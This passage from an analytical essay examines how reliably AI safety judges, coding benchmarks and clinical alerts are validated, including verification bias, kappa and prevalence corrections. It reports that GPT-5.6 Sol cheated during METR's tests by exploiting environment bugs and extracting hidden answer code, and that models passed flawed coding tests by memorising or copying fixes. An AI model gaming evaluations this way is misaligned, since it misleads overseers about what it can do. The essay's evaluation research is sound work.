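These figures cover only the answers that people labelled, all of which a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers filtered the answers this way to save money, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But this is a form of verification bias, since StrongREJECT's scores determined which answers people checked.

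The selection removed the easiest cases. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,100 are plain refusals, 700 are harmless but look suspicious, and 200 are harmful. StrongREJECT flags the 900 that are not plain refusals. A second judge classifies every plain refusal correctly but does no better than chance on the 900 flagged answers.

| | The 900 flagged answers | All 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
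| Second judge's accuracy | 50% | 95.5% |
| Second judge's AUROC | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Share of its flags that are right | 22% | 22% |

The same judge could look useless in the audit and excellent in an ordinary validation, so the audit does not contradict earlier studies in which judges agreed closely with people. But the bottom row of the table is the same in both columns, because all of the second judge's flags are among the 900 suspicious answers. That judge would report 4.5% of answers as harmful, when the true figure is 2%. The audit's warning about inflated attack success rates therefore still holds, although the claim that judges are little better than a coin flip applies only to answers that another judge has already flagged.

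Of the answers StrongREJECT flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. The paper reverses the percentages, reporting 78% as harmful, and calls the mix relatively balanced. The 22% isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision, because the number of labelled answers varied between attacks and models. Nobody labelled the answers StrongREJECT passed as safe, so the audit can't show how many harmful answers it missed.

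Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "harmful". The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model had complied, even if the answer would not work, as with malicious code that would not run. A judge built to detect usable instructions would reasonably disagree with those labels. The labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers reviewed 90 of the 4,272 labels they had bought from an outside service and agreed with 95% of those they reviewed on whether the answer was harmful.

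### Why many attempts make false positives worse

Safety tests commonly count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting answers. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, a model that refused all 10,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000, and so was right about 99.9% of safe answers, a false flag would be almost certain, and the test could count the attack as successful on every request.

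In one of the audit's comparisons, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

This precision correction probably underestimates the success rate of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose the judge flags at least one answer for 90% of requests and 20% of its flags are right. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 18%. But if each of those requests had ten flagged answers, and each flag independently had a 20% chance of being right, about 89% of those requests would have at least one harmful answer, and the real success rate would be about 80%. False flags for the same request probably have a common cause, so the real rate may be between 18% and 80%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request, which helps, but having a person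 read them would settle the question.

They also offer a set of 41 requests that judges grade more accurately, at 70% on average. Using only these would make results more reliable but would leave out the harms that are hardest to judge. For example, the audit suggests subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

### False positives and false negatives in three other studies

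Three smaller studies include labels for both the answers the judge passed as safe and those it flagged, so both kinds of error can be counted. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three commercial models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The other two are the studies of spoken questions and office assistants. For the assistants, the table covers emails written with access to a memory of earlier correspondence.

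| | Lin and colleagues | Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Said and Sani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with human labels | 500 | 855 | 270 |
| Harmful, according to people | 37% | 21% | about 72% |
| False positives | 43 | 112 | 10 |
| False negatives | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 99% | about 87% |
| Specificity | 86% | 83% | about 87% |
| Precision | 81% | 61% | 94% |

All three judges wrongly flagged a similar share of safe answers, but the third missed about 13% of harmful answers, while the others missed 1% or 2%. Almost all of the first two judges' errors were false positives. The third made more false negatives than false positives, partly because its sample contained only about 75 safe answers, ten of which it wrongly flagged. If it had graded the 855 emails with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have made about 90 false positives and 24 false negatives.

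Said and Sani give the judge's false positive rate as 3.7% and comment that it is rarely too strict. That figure is ten errors divided by all 270 answers. Ten errors among about 75 safe answers is about 13%. Their false negative rate of 9.6% also uses all 270 as the denominator, and becomes about 13% of harmful answers. (The exact counts of safe and harmful answers are an inference from the published precision and agreement.)

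The judge's reported confidence in its verdicts averaged 0.99, but only 86.7% of them matched people's verdicts.

Said and Sani also suspected that the judge favoured a related model. On a subset of 150 answers, the judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's answers safe. If the subset was split evenly between the three models, the eight-point gap comes from only four answers. GPT-4o is not a reference standard either, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

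### A judge that checks a medical practice's email

The largest group of emails in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes from an invented medical practice. The assistant answers messages from patients, staff and pharmacies, and keeps notes it can look up later. The danger is that it will put one patient's details into a reply about another.

A human annotator checked 417 replies written with access to these notes. The judge missed none of the roughly 105 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 52 safe ones, about a third of all its flags. It therefore put the share of unsafe replies at about 38%, compared with the annotator's figure of about 25%. Missing none is a good result, although a judge that usually misses 3% of unsafe replies could also miss none in a sample this size by luck.

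In one false positive, a pharmacy asked about aspirin on Michelle Thomson's record and itself mentioned Michael Thompson's cardiac plan. The judge marked the assistant's reply as a breach of confidentiality because it named him too. In another, the judge marked a reply as revealing information about a patient named Thomas Davis, who appeared only in the notes the assistant had retrieved and not in the reply.

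Across the study's three groups of emails, the judge and the annotator disagreed in 159 cases. In 78 of them the judge flagged normal office practice, in 31 it cited information that was not in the reply, and in 26 it counted sharing a person's own data with them as a leak.

If staff read each flagged draft before it goes out, one unnecessary check in three may be acceptable because the judge catches almost every leak. But the judge's count of leaks is about 50% higher than the true number, which matters if the practice wants to know how often the assistant leaks data.

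### Why raw agreement misleads, and what kappa adds

Validation studies often report the percentage of cases in which the judge and people agree. If 3% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe will agree with people 97% of the time, even though it misses every harmful one.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

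In the study of spoken questions, people rated 62.8% of answers safe and the judge rated 54.8% safe. If their ratings were unrelated, they would agree by chance on 51.2% of answers, with both choosing "safe" for 34.4% (0.628 × 0.548) and "unsafe" for 16.8% (0.372 × 0.452). They actually agreed on 90.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the judge that calls everything safe scores 0.

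Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely. They translated answers into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same safety verdict on every version. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, because there were more than two versions. On advice and automated decisions, the judge Command-A's verdicts agreed across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts agreed only 80% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.58.

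Suppose a judge calls 3 of 300 answers unsafe in English and 3 different ones unsafe in French. Its verdicts match on 294 answers, or 98%, but it never calls the same answer unsafe in both languages. Command-A's result could have come about this way. But a low alpha does not prove that a judge is bad. Vishnubhotla and colleagues caution that alpha can fall when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even if judges usually match. In that case, researchers need to test more unsafe answers to find out whether the judge is bad.

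In a pilot by Reynolds, an AI judge graded 54 outputs on several criteria and agreed with Reynolds's labels in 66.7% to 98.1% of cases, depending on the criterion. On most criteria, always giving the most common label would have matched his labels at least as often. The judge disagreed with him on every output he had marked as risky. One person's labels on 54 outputs can't establish how common this problem is, but they show that high overall agreement can hide a failure on every risky output, where errors matter most.

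Kappa has limits too, partly because it changes with the share of answers that are harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the answers are harmful and 0.32 when 3% are. Researchers should therefore not compare kappas from samples with very different shares of harmful answers. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. It is 0.67 for the judge of the office emails and about 0.69 for Said and Sani's judge, although one made almost no false negatives and the other's errors were mostly false negatives.

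Said and Sani themselves report a kappa of 0.692 as the agreement between their two human experts. It may match the judge's kappa by coincidence. If they mislabelled the judge's figure, their paper doesn't show how well the experts agreed with each other. This matters because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree among themselves.

AI judges can agree well with people when the task is narrow. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether an answer to a harmful question matched a written reference answer. On 100 examples, the model agreed with people 95% to 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. This task is easier than deciding what counts as harmful, because the judge only has to compare two texts.

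### Correcting a reported rate

Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate of harmful answers with the Rogan–Gladen correction from the first section. The judge in the study of spoken questions wrongly flags 13.7% of safe answers, so the reported rate would be 13.7% if no answers were harmful. It would be 98.4% if all of them were. The reported rate rises by 0.847 percentage points for each percentage point of true harm. To recover the true rate, researchers subtract 13.7 percentage points (one minus the specificity) from the reported rate and divide the result by 0.847 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

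For this judge, an observed harm rate of 20% corrects to 7.4%, so nearly two-thirds of the reported harm would be judging errors. But the specificity was estimated from only 314 safe answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 10% to 18%. Across that range, the corrected harm rate falls from 11% to 3%.

Correcting for the judge's errors can also raise a rate. Said and Sani found that 64.8% of attack attempts succeeded, which becomes about 70% after correction. Their judge understates harm when the true rate is above 50% and overstates it when the true rate is below that. Their conclusion that all their attack success rates are conservative lower bounds is therefore probably true of the total, but not of every condition. In the safest condition, Claude 4.5 Opus with requests in Hausa about the future, the reported 23.3% would become about 14%.

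### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Lin and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail. With their defence on, the model Qwen2-Audio had an attack success rate of 10.8% on one test set. The correction changes this to −3.4%, but a success rate can't be negative.

That result could be due to chance, because the test had only 250 questions. But on a set of 520 harmful questions, the judge flagged just three of the same defended model's answers, or about 0.6%. If it wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe answers, it would have flagged about 70, a difference too large for chance to explain.

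The reason is probably how the team chose the 500 labelled answers. They drew them from five models, with and without the defence, and added some from attacks on one of the models. This variety makes the check more thorough, but the published table pools all the answers. All 43 false positives came from answers that began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless content, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. A model that often adds such explanations will produce more false positives than one that refuses in a single sentence, which may produce none. The pooled rate of 13.7% may therefore not fit any one model.

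This also weakens the team's conclusion that their results, if anything, understate how much the defence helps. They reason that the judge overestimates harm, so the true attack success rates must be lower than reported. But the size of the improvement depends on the false positives in both conditions. The reported rate for Qwen2-Audio was 51.6% without the defence, 41 points higher than with it. If the judge wrongly flagged 30% of safe answers from the undefended model and 5% from the defended one, the true rates would be about 31% and 6%, an improvement of only 25 points.

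In a similar case, Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an AI office assistant answer the same 855 emails with and without its memory, and a human annotator checked both sets of replies.

| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20 points |
| Unsafe, according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11 points |
| Judge's false positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% | 12 points |

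Memory made the assistant less safe, but the judge's errors made the effect look almost twice as large as it was. The judge produced far more false positives when the assistant had access to memory, so correcting both rates with a single pooled specificity would not have removed this bias.

The study's main finding is that violations increase as the memory grows. The researchers argue that the judge's errors can't have created this trend, because they come from the judge's reasoning, not the amount of memory. They may be right, but one common error in the table was to treat a person's own data as a leak, and a larger memory gives the assistant more of that data to mention. The researchers could settle the question by calculating the false positive rate separately for small and large memories.

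### Methods that use new human labels

The safest way to avoid relying on error rates measured on other answers is to label a random sample of the answers being graded. Researchers can then combine these labels with the judge's verdicts on all the other answers, using one of several methods.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and the judge flags 2,000 of them. People label 500 answers chosen at random and find 43 harmful. The judge flagged 42 of the harmful answers and 68 of the 457 safe ones. By chance, the share of flagged answers is slightly higher in the sample (22%) than in the full set (20%).

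| Method | Estimated share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Judge's flags without correction | 20.0% |
| Human labels alone | 8.6% |
| Precision correction | 7.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic form | 6.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted form | 7.8% |
| Maximum likelihood | 7.8% |

Precision correction multiplies the 20% by the share of flags that were right, 42 of 110. It does not count harmful answers the judge missed. That makes little difference here, because the judge missed only one in the sample, but it would matter much more with a judge like Said and Sani's. Precision also changes with the share of harmful answers, so precision measured on one model or attack should not be used to correct results from another.

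The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from the sample, but not the share of the sample that people found harmful (8.6%). Leaving out that share makes sense when the labelled answers come from somewhere else, but here it discards useful information.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's rate for the full set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample. In the sample, people found 8.6% harmful and the judge flagged 22%, so the method subtracts 13.4 points from the judge's full-set rate of 20%. It doesn't assume that the judge's error rates match those in any earlier study. But in this example its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for the human labels alone, so the researchers would do better to use only the human labels.

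An extension called PPI++ solves this by weighting the judge's verdicts according to how closely they follow the human labels. Here the best weight is about 0.38, which lowers the standard error to about 1.05 points. Adding 200 human labels would lower it about as much.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method for cases with few human labels. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that makes all the observed counts most probable. With few labels, it can produce implausible error rates for the judge. The new method, constrained maximum likelihood, searches only within set limits on the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate.

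The researchers set the limits for each rate by calculating a 75% credible interval from the human labels, a range that should contain the true value with 75% probability. The limits get tighter as the number of labels grows. If people found only two harmful answers and the judge caught both, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 50% to 96%. With 20 out of 20, it would run from 91% to 99%. In the example with 500 labels, both estimated error rates already fall within their limits, so the constraint makes no difference.

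An interval that doesn't contain the true rate biases the result, and two 75% intervals will both contain the true rates only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. On simulated and real evaluation data, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike, a modest gain equivalent to making the typical error about 5% smaller.

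A second version sorts answers into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately for each group. It did better, with a mean squared error up to 30% lower than the best alternative. Grouping answers this way could help with a judge that is often wrong about refusals with long explanations, if the judge is also less confident about them. It would help much less with a judge whose confidence is 0.99 for almost every answer.

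Both versions assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model and are sampled in the same way. The 6,642 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would not meet this condition, because they include no answers that StrongREJECT passed as safe. Researchers can use them to correct for answers StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, but not to estimate how many harmful answers it missed.

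## How evaluators come to rely on automated results

Each of these methods needs new human labels, and evaluators may be reluctant to pay for labelling twice. They can instead rely on an earlier check of the judge, or on a published score, without finding out whether it applies to the answers they now want to grade. When a team accepts a faulty judge or test, the fault affects every result that depends on it, whereas a physician who follows wrong advice does so for one patient at a time.

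### How one validation gets stretched

Suppose a team checks a judge on 500 short chatbot answers and finds that it agrees with people 93% of the time. A second team then uses the judge on long transcripts of an AI agent writing software, and cites the 93% as proof that the judge works. Readers of the second team's paper will probably assume that somebody has checked the judge on transcripts, though nobody has. Much smaller changes than this can alter a judge's error rates, as giving the office assistant a memory did.

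A single agreement figure can also hide large differences within a sample. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared an AI fact-checker's verdicts with careful human labels on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined the rater's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

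The rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Its accuracy was only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and about 92% on the rest. Those 280 sentences were 15% of the total but produced nearly half of its errors. A team that used the rater mainly on difficult claims and quoted the 87.7% would greatly overstate its accuracy.

Evaluators can repeat the validation on the new outputs, but cheap labels may not be accurate enough for this. Jain and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for about 800 hours of rating and got five or six usable ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, both less accurate than the AI. A team that validated the AI against these labels would have counted many of its correct verdicts as errors. Labels accurate enough to serve as a reference standard cost more,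 which makes it tempting to keep citing the old figure.

### What raters do with an AI's verdict

An AI assistant might help human raters produce better labels for less money. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

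Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences for which their AI rater had low confidence. They ran ten experiments, each with about 72 crowdworkers. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. The table shows how the main forms of help changed the crowdworkers' accuracy on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was lowest.

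| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

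Only search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, raters with evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The two figures for unaided raters imply an overall baseline nearer 67% than 69.3%, so the benefit may be slightly larger than reported.)

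Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were the most accurate when the AI was right, at 86%, but this help was also among the most harmful when the AI was wrong. If their overall accuracy was about 70%, they must have scored only about 45% on the sentences the AI got wrong. Because the analysis counted each sentence as either accurate or inaccurate, nearly all of those errors were agreements with a wrong verdict.

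The researchers warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. Some groups could also see that its confidence was 62% or lower, yet they still made the AI's mistakes more often than they would have without help. When raters saw only a wrong verdict, their accuracy was lower than without help. That difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

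Evidence probably helps because raters can check a quotation, which can be correct even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Evidence may be harder to provide for safety judgements, because a rater can look up when a bridge opened but can't find a quotation that settles whether a chatbot's advice on chemistry is detailed enough to be dangerous.

Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human ratings. They accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the other sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which tends to overstate how accurate a method would be on new ones.

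Practice may also explain part of the two-point gain from evidence, because many of the raters who saw evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference in that round, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall. A team that tests an assistant only once, on inexperienced raters, may therefore keep using it after it has started to reduce their accuracy.

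### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Coding benchmarks usually rely on software tests instead of an AI judge. This looks more objective, but the tests can be wrong too.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. Each describes a bug or a missing feature and comes with tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed it. A model receives the description but not the tests, and solves a problem only if its code passes all the tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after paying for three expert reviews of each of 1,699 candidate problems. AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models, and OpenAI also used it to track progress under its safety framework.

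OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they found. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

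The tests were adequate for their original purpose of checking one fix by developers who knew what they had written. They became unreliable when the benchmark's creators reused them to grade any other solution.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the 27.6% of the benchmark that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500. The other 362 are unlikely to have tests that reject every reasonable solution, because o3 passed them consistently. However, their tests could be weak enough to pass incorrect code, and an audit of failures would not find that flaw.

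If the 82 flawed problems could not be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, to 80.9%, so flaws in the tests may explain part of the apparent slowdown. But models can pass a flawed test if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one problem that required an unmentioned parameter, it recalled which software release had introduced that parameter. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce an original fix or details of a problem's description. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or more exposure to the benchmark during training.

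OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classified 249 as broken (34.1%). The two reviews agree fairly well, but neither covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%.

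The engineers sensibly formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's analysis, but they gave their final labels afterwards. The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that seeing the analysis could have shifted some labels towards the AI's view. The engineers classified more tasks as broken than the agents did, so they were not simply copying the AI. Publishing their first opinions next to the final labels would show how much the analysis changed their judgments.

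The high pass rate is itself a reason for concern. Some of the broken tasks were flawed mainly because their tests were too weak, which makes a task easier. But almost a quarter of all tasks had other flaws, mostly ones that would make a fair solution fail. A model that failed all of these could not reach 80.3%, so the best models must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or finding the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

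### One model, three scores

Even with sound tests, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's graph of these horizons as "Exhibit A" for exponential progress in AI, so people outside METR put a lot of weight on it.

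GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
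|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. If evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, its success rate is 30% and its horizon would be below 20 hours. If they discard those attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon would be about 20 hours. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon would be above 20 hours.

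Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but may understate its ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding attempts that involved cheating can overstate the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. Cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules.

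The choice can reverse a comparison between models. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol seems less capable than that model if its horizon is 11.3 hours, and far more capable if it is 270 hours. The standard rule gives the fairer comparison, but the confidence interval for its estimate extends to 40 hours. Estimates this high are also unstable because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out.

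METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Readers who see only "11.3 hours" or "270 hours" in a headline don't learn the scoring rule or METR's doubts about the result.

### Developers who rate their own progress

Outsiders have even less information to judge results by when a company measures its own work with its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction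 while a person supervises.

Anthropic's own models rated 26% of the company's AI R&D work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based its index on internal records, including Slack messages, and found no fully autonomous area of research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

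Small errors in distinguishing two adjacent levels could change the results. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, or at AL4. If the rater mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other errors, the true AL4 share would be about 19%, not 26%.

A constant error of this kind probably can't explain the rise since February, though. If AI was already collaborating on much of the work then, the same error would have pushed February's figure well above 1%. A change in the records could have affected the trend, for example if AI agents began writing more of the messages the rater reads. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the AI's ratings.

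Human self-ratings can be unreliable too. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks with or without early-2025 AI tools. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased their time by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

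METR raised a similar concern about the staff surveys in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

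METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results, which METR published in November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort.

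Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they would finish the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. A reader who took "12 times as productive" to mean 12 times the progress would greatly overestimate the gain.

METR's assessment supports the general claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it doesn't validate the 26% figure. METR acknowledges that the benchmark index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The result also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because METR included models the company had not released.

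A company can also understate its own progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Outsiders can't easily check that finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

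## How an alert threshold is chosen and tested

A hospital that is considering an alert can test it on its own patients, whereas outsiders can do little to check a company's rating of its own research. The hospital first decides what staff will do when the alert appears. It then sets a reference standard, samples patients as they occur in practice, chooses a threshold on one set of patients and tests it on another. Before anyone relies on the alert, the hospital runs the software without showing its alerts to staff. Once the alert is live, the hospital repeats the checks on a schedule.

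### The action and the reference standard

An alert has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose an intensive care warning that compares the risk implied by clinicians' notes with the risk implied by measurements. They note that the forecast horizon must be at least as long as the team's response time. For example, a warning one hour ahead comes too late if a doctor needs two hours to reach the patient.

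Another cited study examined a sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients. After adjustment, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that an alert helps only if clinicians respond promptly.

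Which alerts count as successes also depends on the action they are meant to prompt. At the University of Michigan, 12% of alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model were useful if the aim was a bedside assessment, but under 3% were useful if the aim was to give antibiotics sooner, because most of the flagged patients with sepsis had already received them.

The hospital should choose the reference standard before it sees any results, because the same scores can look much better under one definition of sepsis than under another. Martin-Loeches and Cai prefer physiological events, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure, to treatment decisions, because a model that reads clinicians' notes could otherwise score well by predicting the team's plans.

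### Checking more than the flagged patients

Reviewing records is expensive, so a hospital may check mainly the patients its software flagged. This causes verification bias, which also affected the audit of AI judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

In the invented hospital from the first section, the software flags 1,150 of 10,000 patients, including 180 of the 300 true cases. Suppose reviewers check all the flagged patients and a random tenth of the 8,850 others, among whom they find 12 more true cases. If they pool these records without weighting them, sensitivity appears to be 94% (180 of 192). But each of the 12 represents ten true cases among the unflagged patients, so the correct estimate is 180 of 300, or 60%. Pooling would also make specificity appear to be 47% instead of 90%, because the pooled records include only a tenth of the patients who were correctly left unflagged.

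With the right weights, this design works well and avoids almost 8,000 reviews, but the estimate is less precise. With only twelve cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Checking only flagged patients would have given no information about missed cases. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* covers a related problem in studies that deliberately include a larger share of cases than of non-cases.

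### Net benefit

Every threshold trades missed cases against false alerts, so choosing one requires judging how bad each is. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a method that includes this judgment, starting from p, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile.

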